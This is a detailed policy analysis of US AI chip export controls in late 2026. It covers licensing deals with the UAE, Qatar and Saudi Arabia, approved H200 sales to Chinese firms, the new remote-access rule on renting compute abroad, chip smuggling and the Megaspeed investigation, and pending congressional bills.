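In May 2025 President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, just after his administration had announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The visit produced an AI cooperation framework with the UAE and company deals in all three countries. They were accompanied by investment promises so large that they are better read as signs of goodwill than as budgets. The UAE had pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the White House valued its economic partnership with Qatar at $1.2 trillion or more, roughly five times Qatar's annual GDP.

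Stargate UAE was the largest AI project to come out of the visit. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes it as one gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The partners announced that G42 would build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply the chips. Epoch AI expects G42, an Emirati company, to own the chips as well. If it does, the project depends on how US export law treats both the Emirati owner and the American operators.

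Despite the frameworks, each chip purchase still needed a licence because the UAE and Saudi Arabia remained in Country Group D:4, and BIS was slow to grant licences. It approved American companies first. By the autumn of 2025, Microsoft and Oracle had permission to use advanced chips in the UAE, on what Smith called "very strict conditions", but G42 did not. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly held back G42's chips until it had pressed the UAE to act on its investment pledges.

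### The approvals of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, while the Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington, the U.S. Commerce Department approved chip sales to the two state-backed Gulf companies, G42 and Humain. Under the terms in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Business Recorder put the value of 35,000 Blackwell chips at about $1 billion. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, welcomed the decision as a milestone and, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), tied it to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy, chip manufacturing and critical minerals.

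The 35,000 chips approved are well above the Diffusion Rule's quota, which would have let the whole UAE import about 20,000 GB200 chips over three years. But G42 had asked for 100,000 a year, and Humain said on the day of the approval that it planned to buy 600,000. At the power figures given earlier, 35,000 chips would use between a third and a half of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE.

Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. It said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open when it announced the deal. Bloomberg's sources described terms in the wider agreements with both countries to prevent diversion to adversaries, but would not list the conditions on the chips. Humain had said publicly that it would not buy Huawei equipment. *US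 Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a policy memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington research institute, describes the approvals as a regulatory precedent and a central part of what it calls "Compute Diplomacy". They set a precedent for selling to Gulf state companies under licence, with a cap and with conditions, though all three lasted less than eight months for G42.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

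BIS issued the new rule on 10 July 2026, and it took effect the same day, with no public comment period. Its title in the Federal Register is *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. BIS removed the UAE from Country Group D:4 and from D:3, the group for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and added it to A:5. The rule is narrower than Just Security's description of it as lifting restrictions on AI chip exports to the UAE.

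Joining A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept it for the UAE. A supplier can skip the licence only if the ultimate consignee (the party that receives the goods) and all the end users are on an approved list. The purchaser and any middlemen don't have to be on it. A Dubai property developer that wants its own cluster therefore still needs a licence. BIS appears to have kept this arrangement in the November 2026 rule.

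The approved list, as BIS published it in July, has three parts:

| Approved recipients | Advanced chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

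The "other sensitive goods" are those that suppliers can ship under Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for close partners. They include some military items, commercial satellites and equipment for oil production and civil nuclear power. BIS says American companies will use the exception partly for data-centre security equipment such as thermal cameras.

As written, the approval of government agencies covers the police and the intelligence services as well as the army, because BIS named no exceptions. It does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors. BIS therefore never conducts its human rights review when an Emirati security service buys a cluster for itself. Strategic Trade Authorization also covers some crime control items. BIS could still put a particular agency on the Entity List, but it would have to act on its own initiative.

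Anthropic is not on the list, and BIS gave no reason. Anthropic therefore cannot import its own chips into the UAE without a licence or an approval. Its models can probably still run there, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on the list and all sell access to them.

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which take part in ordinary licence reviews, have no formal role. BIS considers US national security and foreign policy interests, including how well the applicant can comply with the rules and whether it has done so before. Approval covers all later shipments of advanced chips, with no numerical limit.

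Companies on the list must still comply with part 744 of the EAR, which controls end uses and end users. Part 744 became more important in November 2026, when BIS added the new control on renting computing power to Chinese companies to it. Just Security had warned in July that China's remote access to Emirati data centres would no longer be limited, because BIS had imposed the earlier limits through licences. In law, the November rule closes much of that gap, but BIS still has less information than it would get from licence applications and reports.

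### The deadline of 6 April 2027

G42 and Core42 have the weakest position on the list. BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to stay approved, but it did not define a US company. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the talks who expect American investors to own most of G42. That might not be enough under BIS's headquarters test, which does not depend on shareholders' nationality. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), says becoming a US company could mean moving headquarters, gaining an American parent or changing the shareholding. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring.

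The binding text is stricter than the introduction. Under a note to the list, both companies' approval expires automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for a company that has become American. On that wording, G42 needs BIS to act to keep its approval whether or not it has become American, so the administration keeps some influence over it.

The date is also awkward for Stargate UAE, because most of the chips would probably arrive after G42's approval runs out. Epoch AI does not expect the full gigawatt until January 2028. G42 could import as many chips as it can get before April, since the rule does not cap the number. It could apply for renewal, or OpenAI or Oracle could receive the chips instead. EnterpriseAM reports that Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. These sites may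 help Core42 argue that it is already partly an American business.

### Qatar's 300,000 chips

Qatar obtained a larger number on stricter terms. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), dated 23 November. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the state-owned AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar "operated by U.S. companies". Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), a Dow Jones report, says American companies own those data centres, but Commerce promised only that American companies would operate them. A Qatari fund could own the building and the chips and hire an American company to run them, much as in Abu Dhabi.

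The deal has conditions on physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier checks who its customers are and how they will use the product. BIS is to monitor compliance, but Commerce did not publish the conditions. Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* notes that the Qatari state news agency gave no sites, sums or timetable for the AI partnership that Qatar and the US signed in Washington. Qatar had joined Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing technology supply chains, in January 2026.

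Commerce also did not name a chip model. The 2025 approvals set limits in GB300 equivalents, so a faster chip would presumably have used up more of the allowance. Qatar's allowance is simply 300,000 chips, and on that wording a chip that Nvidia releases in 2028 counts the same as a Blackwell. If all 300,000 were Blackwells, they would need about 870 megawatts of facility power, several times what the chips approved in 2025 would need.

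Under the July rule, approved buyers in the UAE have no numerical limit, at least until April. They also need no licence, so BIS cannot attach conditions to one. Dow Jones leaves out this rule when it compares the 300,000 for Qatar with the 35,000 each for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which makes Qatar look like the most favoured of the three.

### Saudi Arabia and the xAI project

Saudi Arabia has no arrangement like the UAE's. It remains in Country Group D:4, so Humain needs a licence for anything beyond its November 2025 approval. An American company that equips a site in Saudi Arabia also needs a licence.

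Humain's firm plans are much smaller than its targets. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) describes an expanded agreement with Nvidia for up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. The first 6,000, Blackwell B300s, are due in the last quarter of 2026, and 21,000 of the next generation, Vera Rubin, are due from mid-2027. The total is below the 35,000 that BIS approved, but BIS measures that approval in GB300-equivalents, and a Rubin chip is several times as fast as a GB300. The order may therefore exceed the approval, and Humain may need another.

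The same article covers a planned campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, which Humain is developing with DataVolt, the company that will own and run it. Work began in September 2026, and 100 megawatts are under construction. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of that from late 2027. Humain's targets are 1.7 gigawatts in 2027 and 3 gigawatts by 2030, but an earlier Semafor report gave 1.9 gigawatts for 2030, so the 2030 target is a weak guide to what Humain will build.

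In November 2025, Humain and xAI announced plans for data centres in Saudi Arabia, including one of 500 megawatts. A site of that size would need about 170,000 Blackwell chips, nearly five times the number approved for Humain. No construction date or export approval for the site has been made public. The Nvidia agreement reserves 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, which could be xAI, but nobody has confirmed this. EnterpriseAM calls Nebius Humain's first international anchor customer, which suggests that xAI had not already signed a firm contract.

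### Approved, delivered and running

Announcements of chip deals usually give the number that a government has approved, which is the upper limit on what a company may buy. Delivery depends on money, supply and, in the Gulf since early 2026, on Iranian strikes. Chips that have arrived still need a finished building and a power connection. The public figures in early December 2026 show a wide gap between approval and use:

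| Buyer | Approved | Delivered | Running | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 35,000 GB300-equivalents in 2025; no limit from July 2026 to April 2027 | A "first batch" of unknown size by July 2026 | Nothing yet at Stargate UAE | Commerce, Federal Register, Just Security, Epoch AI |
| Listed US companies in the UAE | No limit since July 2026 | No total published | Some, in existing cloud data centres | Federal Register, EnterpriseAM |
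| Humain | 35,000 GB300-equivalents | Some Blackwells in December 2025; 6,000 B300s due by the end of 2026 | Some, reportedly for government services | Commerce, Just Security, EnterpriseAM |
| QAI | 100,000 through 2028 | None announced | None announced | Commerce |
| US-operated sites in Qatar | 200,000 through 2028 | None announced | None announced | Commerce |

The American companies were the first to run advanced chips in the Gulf, and no published figures show that the state companies have caught up. Those in the UAE could do so quickly, because licensing is no longer the obstacle there.

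### What the United States got in return

BIS defended the July rule mainly as a reward for an ally. It cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024 and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. According to the Hindustan Times, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Emirati officials had lobbied Washington against starting the war. After it began, they asked the White House for the better trade status and pointed out that India had gained similar benefits after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016.

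Money was another reason for the change. Freifeld (2026) notes in the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that it could bring revenue to American technology companies. BIS put Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, but that figure probably includes pledges and financial holdings, because official American statistics have put direct investment in the tens of billions.

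The administration also wants its partners to build on American rather than Chinese technology. The Gulf companies' promises lend this argument some support, since G42 promised to drop Huawei and Humain promised not to buy from it. The argument is less convincing as a reason for dropping the licences. EnterpriseAM notes that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, so a Gulf company that wants to train frontier models has little choice of supplier. G42 also made its promises while it still needed a licence for every purchase, and the United States could have kept asking for such promises.

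BIS adds that the UAE now has a working export control system and hosts an American export control officer. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that being a good partner against Iran does not prove that a country can keep a data centre secure. He is right to separate the two. The UAE's record in the war is evidence of loyalty to the United States, but it has little bearing on whether someone in Abu Dhabi would rent chips to a Chinese front company.

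Just Security argues that the United States gave up a great deal for very little. Without licences, the US government sees less of what happens in Emirati data centres and has less legal power to protect the models there from theft. The UAE seems to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. Its main reported promise, that G42 will become an American company, has no agreed meaning. The critics may underrate what the UAE had already given, including the 2024 break with Huawei and its part in a war that led to Iranian missile strikes on its territory. There may also be private commitments, but unpublished promises are hard for Congress or anyone else to enforce.

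Just Security also predicted that Saudi Arabia, the other Gulf states and Israel would ask for the same treatment. Within five months Qatar had its 300,000 chips, and Nvidia had announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 in Israel by 2030. Neither country has received a licence-free list like the UAE's.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues in EnterpriseAM that the Gulf states gain autonomy over time by making themselves part of America's computing network. If so, the United States and the Gulf states depend on each other, especially since MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

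### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

The dispute over the July rule is also about money that went to the president's family. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the family had recently started. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 lists $263 million from the sale of that stake. Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42, which received its first chip approval ten months after the deal and free access to chips eight months after that.

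*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, describes a separate transaction in which the fund MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. A stablecoin's issuer holds the dollars behind it and can earn interest on them. At 4 per cent, $2 billion earns $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stay in circulation. MGX is not on the approved list, but BIS wrote in the rule that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications for chips and servers in the UAE that involve the fund.

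The White House denies any conflict of interest. At a House hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, said the arrangement looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump family members or World Liberty executives. He also called the rule one of the administration's most significant achievements. Senator Elizabeth Warren, also a Democrat, wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

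The order of events does not prove that the payments bought the chips. The war could plausibly explain the timing of the July rule. Humain received the same allowance as G42 in 2025, although no comparable Saudi purchase from the family's company has come to light. The sentence about MGX is harder to explain, because BIS made no such promise to any other company in the rule and gave no reason for this one. Kessler's answer also does not establish what the president or his advisers discussed. When a company applies for a licence, several departments record their views in a file that a congressional committee can ask to see. Under the July rule, G42's purchases no longer create such a file.

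## How do companies from China and other embargoed states obtain compute?

Chinese companies run part of their AI work on Chinese chips, such as the Huawei chips at Horinger. To use American chips, they must buy them under a licence from BIS, rent them in a data centre outside China, or obtain them through smuggling. BIS relaxed its licensing policy in January 2026 and restricted renting in November, and in early December Congress was close to tightening the law further. Nearly all the public evidence is about China. Companies from Russia, Iran and the other states in Country Group D:5 face most of the same restrictions, but there are few figures on what they obtain.

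### Buying chips under licence

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to Chinese buyers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) put the decision into effect from 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's TPP is 15,832, according to National Law Review (2026). AMD's rival MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so the Bureau appears to have set the limit just high enough to include it. Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000, is far above the limit.

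The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If ByteDance wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial. BIS does not explain why it is stricter about a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia than about one in China. One effect of covering only US exports is that every chip licensed under the policy must pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tests samples and the government can collect its 25 per cent.

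To protect American customers, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. It may send China and Macau no more than half as many chips of a given model as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users from China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, so BIS evidently foresaw that a Russian or Iranian company might rent H200s inside China. After delivery, BIS relies largely on the Chinese buyer to control who uses the chips. The conditions that BIS summarises in the rule's introduction do not mention surveillance of Chinese citizens, although companies placed on the Entity List for such surveillance remain subject to that list's restrictions.

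The government's share of the revenue raises a separate legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* discusses the earlier deal over the weaker H20 chip and suggests that Congress may want to examine the government's authority to take such payments. It also reports that some former officials were concerned that the administration was trading national security decisions for revenue.

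On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing data that BIS normally keeps confidential. Suppliers had asked to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved about a quarter of them, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) gives the exact number as 879,868. The committee's document lists approved orders as "not shipped" (Mathur, 2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, more than half of Colossus 2 and nearly eleven times Horinger.

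| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Chips approved by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 |
| DiDi | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba had sought about 950,000 chips, while BIS approved the full requests from Tencent, Baidu and BYD. Since January 2025, Tencent had been on a Pentagon list of companies accused of helping China's military, and the June 2026 list also named Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips, but the January rule excludes military users and uses. BIS must therefore have accepted that Tencent would keep its 150,000 chips away from the military work the Pentagon suspected it of.

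Deliveries began later and stayed small. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Mast's committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips and, according to Eastland and Ford, first allowed sales in Nvidia's quarter ending in July. In the next quarter, which ended in October, Nvidia's H200 sales to China came to $2.4 billion, or 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If Nvidia charged between $25,000 and $30,000 a chip, it sold 80,000 to 96,000 that quarter, around a tenth of the number that BIS had approved by May across all suppliers. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones.

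Nvidia's accounts show that customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion, about 8 per cent of its revenue, in the three months to 26 July, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). H200 sales to China made up less than $1 billion of that. The rest is not in itself evidence of smuggling, because the figure covers all of Nvidia's products, including graphics cards for games, and a Chinese server maker may resell chips to customers elsewhere.

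### Renting chips outside China

The EAR control goods, software and technology. When a Chinese company rents a cluster in Johor, it sends data over a network and receives results, but the chips stay in Malaysia. In guidance quoted by WilmerHale, BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

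The October 2023 chip rule did not change this advice. Its headquarters test covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not mention rented computing power, so Chinese companies could apparently still rent the chips they could no longer buy for their foreign subsidiaries. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips as a result, ranking well above what the size of their economies would suggest.

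American companies also did business with these tenants. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. This is an informed estimate that outsiders cannot easily check, because operators rarely name their tenants.

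The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted this rental business, but BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS also told suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a rental company would use their chips to train AI models for Chinese firms, because the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier that finds a red flag must make enquiries, and it can ship if the answers are satisfactory.

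Congress meanwhile considered giving BIS explicit power over compute rental. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed but which has not become law, would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to controlled equipment when that access might seriously endanger US national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The licence would apply to the access itself, whether or not anyone had recently shipped a chip. BIS supported the bill but issued its own rule before Congress had finished.

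### The remote access rule, section 744.24

BIS's new control in section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026, applies to the hardware. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced computing items to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies assigned to Country Group D:5 or Macau under the headquarters test.

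A site crosses the threshold when it gives such companies access to 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832), or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. National Law Review puts the number for B200s at 334. Those would need about one megawatt of facility power, a tiny fraction of what DayOne Nusajaya has. The threshold is less than half of each customer's yearly allowance under the AI Diffusion Rule.

A cluster just below the threshold is too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but it is still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have almost the same computing power as H100s. With 757 chips, the same work would take about five months.

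Operators cannot avoid the control by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which share resources or balance workloads as a single system, even if only a network connects them. Unconnected sites count separately, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Those chips would be little use for one large training run but would work well for inference. It is also not entirely clear how to count several tenants at one site. WilmerHale describes the threshold as applying to the total that all covered companies receive there, while Katten advises operators to track each customer group.

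Using a middleman does not avoid the control either, because it covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) and Katten both say that it applies when a tenant from another country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it. On that reading, if a Singaporean firm rented a large cluster in Johor to run a chatbot for a Chinese bank, the control could cover the whole arrangement.

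A supplier that wants to show it did not know of a prohibited use must obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each tenant. If the operator refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Nvidia and the server makers therefore have to know about their customers' customers. The checks are less reliable when ownership records are poor, as they can be for a new company in an offshore jurisdiction.

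Tenants may change several times during a chip's life. If an operator starts giving Chinese companies access above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement in writing. BIS offers no licence exceptions and does not exempt American operators. Amazon, for example, can import chips into Thailand without a licence, but it needs one to rent 1,000 H100s there to ByteDance.

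The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, as National Law Review points out, because their chips have not been exported. Section 744.24 therefore does not stop ByteDance from renting chips in Virginia that it cannot rent in Johor. US authorities can at least inspect a site in Virginia and demand its records, which may be why BIS began with sites abroad.

A data centre that already provides this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and applying by that date is not enough. BIS reviews these applications case by case, and how slowly it handled the Gulf licences suggests that some operators will still be waiting for an answer at the deadline. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators without a licence face future export restrictions. For a company that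 is still expanding, losing access to new chips may be worse than a fine.

BIS exempted computing power that a company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. Systems that generate new content, such as text or images, do not qualify, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose main product, TikTok, depends on recommendations. But Katten points out that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by stating that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Even if BIS resolves this, the exemption will be hard to police, because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night.

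### BIS's authority and the 2023 claim

BIS's legal case is strongest for new shipments. The Export Control Reform Act allows BIS to regulate exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and BIS has for decades restricted goods based on what the recipient would do with them. A licence requirement for chips going to a site with large Chinese tenants fits that practice. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls".

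BIS's claim over chips already abroad is more open to challenge, since no chips move when a data centre signs a new tenant. BIS can point out that the EAR define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user. An operator could reply that it is still renting out computing power, as it was before, and that BIS is regulating a service, which the agency itself had placed outside the EAR. WilmerHale adds that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress described as an expansion of the agency's authority. That support is limited evidence against BIS's claim, because an agency may want a clear statute even when it believes it already has the power.

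In 2024 American courts stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which helps the operators. But the Export Control Reform Act shields BIS's rules from most ordinary court challenges, so an operator might have to risk a penalty before a judge would hear the argument.

BIS also says that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review presents the claim as a retroactive ban on selling computing power to China, but the version that WilmerHale describes is narrower. In BIS's view, section 744.23 already required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips or was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. The older test depends on a tenant's share of the site and the new one on the absolute amount, so they cover different cases. The table applies both to imagined sites in Germany, each with one Chinese tenant:

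| Size of site | Rented to the Chinese tenant | New control, above 12 million TPP | BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, above half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 500 | No licence | No licence |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | Licence | No licence |
| 600 H100s | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| 1,000 H100s | 900 | Licence | Licence |

BIS's reading of "for an entity" is reasonable in some cases. If ByteDance orders a data centre and fills it, the chips are for ByteDance in any ordinary sense, even if another company takes delivery. The reading is harder to defend when an independent operator built the site before finding tenants, who turned out to be Chinese. When BIS discussed rental companies in May 2025, it warned about weapons and military intelligence but didn't say that chips for a site used mostly by Chinese companies needed a licence, as one would expect if it already believed this.

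American courts have overturned penalties when an agency had not given companies fair notice of what it prohibited, so BIS would probably have trouble fining an operator for Chinese tenants it took on in 2024, unless a Chinese company was the real buyer. BIS may still get results without going to court, because a supplier that needs licences for future sales has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it and accept its invitation to report past violations. The law firm Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before reporting anything.

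### Chinese tenants in the UAE

Section 744.24 applies in Abu Dhabi as it does in Johor, and being on the approved list does not exempt G42. G42 would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba.

It could rent out only a small amount without one. The 35,000 GB300-equivalents approved for G42 in 2025 have a combined TPP of about 1.9 billion, at 54,000 per B300 chip, and the threshold is about 0.6 per cent of that. Just Security's July warning about unlimited Chinese access to Emirati sites therefore no longer describes the law.

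Without licence applications, BIS must rely on suppliers' checks, G42's own records and whatever the BIS officer in the country can find out to enforce the rules. G42 has good reason to be careful while it is waiting for chips and for a decision on renewing its approval, but it will have less to lose once its clusters are complete.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smuggled chips do not appear in customs statistics, so every estimate of their number is rough. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If the median is about right, smugglers brought more chips into China that year than Nvidia appears to have sold there under licence in its best quarter of H200 sales.

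Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents, such as procurement notices and construction contracts. According to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*, Reuters found plans and sites worth over $3 billion that depended on restricted Nvidia chips. This sum does not show how many chips were obtained, because it includes buildings and power supply, and some of the projects may never get their chips. The plans do suggest that the organisations behind them expected to be able to get restricted chips.

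Prosecutors have broken up some smuggling networks. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in one such case. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips to China and elsewhere. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of the median estimate of chips smuggled in a single year.

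The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has had far greater political effects, although no authority has publicly established that the company smuggled anything. Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips and sold computing power to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, according to Expansión's *Crónica de una renuncia* (2026). Mint's *Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) reports that BIS began investigating in late 2024 whether Megaspeed had sent chips to China. Suspicion arose partly because an American official visiting a Malaysian data centre that year found Nvidia equipment still in its packaging. The owner may have been planning to ship it on, or the building may not have been ready. Nvidia defended its dealings with Megaspeed.

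The case shows that renting out chips and smuggling them can look similar from outside. If Megaspeed kept the chips in Malaysia and let Alibaba use them remotely, it was selling a service that BIS had advised was not an export. If it sent the chips to China without a licence, it broke the law. Its orders to Nvidia would have been the same in both cases, and its list of customers might have been too.

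In October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was passing information to Beijing while she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The two are not related. China rejects the allegation, and in November the US Attorney General said the Justice Department had not determined whether she was a spy. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its board.

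Singapore's investigation concerns commercial offences. According to *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026), the police did not have enough evidence to link Alice Huang to suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, for which she received a stern warning. Singapore has barred her from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

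Malaysia has started to check whether chips imported by Megaspeed's local subsidiary have since left the country. Its trade minister has also said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Comparing the two figures can help show whether the imported chips are in use at the site. A site that has imported 10,000 Blackwell chips should draw about 29 megawatts at full capacity. If it draws only five megawatts for months, most of the chips are idle or elsewhere.

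### The bills before Congress

The Megaspeed affair strengthened support for bills that had been in Congress for months. The AI Overwatch Act deals with licensed sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). As first introduced, the bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, and would let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would seldom stop a sale that the White House wanted. The notice might matter more than the power to block a licence, because it could have let members learn of Tencent's 150,000 chips before BIS approved them, instead of at least six months afterwards.

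To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of showing which country they are in. A third bill, the Match Act, covers chipmaking equipment.

By 4 December 2026 all three were close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, had agreed to include them in the annual defence bill with few changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the final text of this one was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass it. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had kept a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, out of the defence bill.

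The final definitions could also affect the Gulf. An amendment Mast drafted in June (House Rules Committee, 2026) defines an "allied country" as one that was in Country Group A on 1 January 2026. The UAE joined that group in July, so it would not count as an ally if Congress kept the date.

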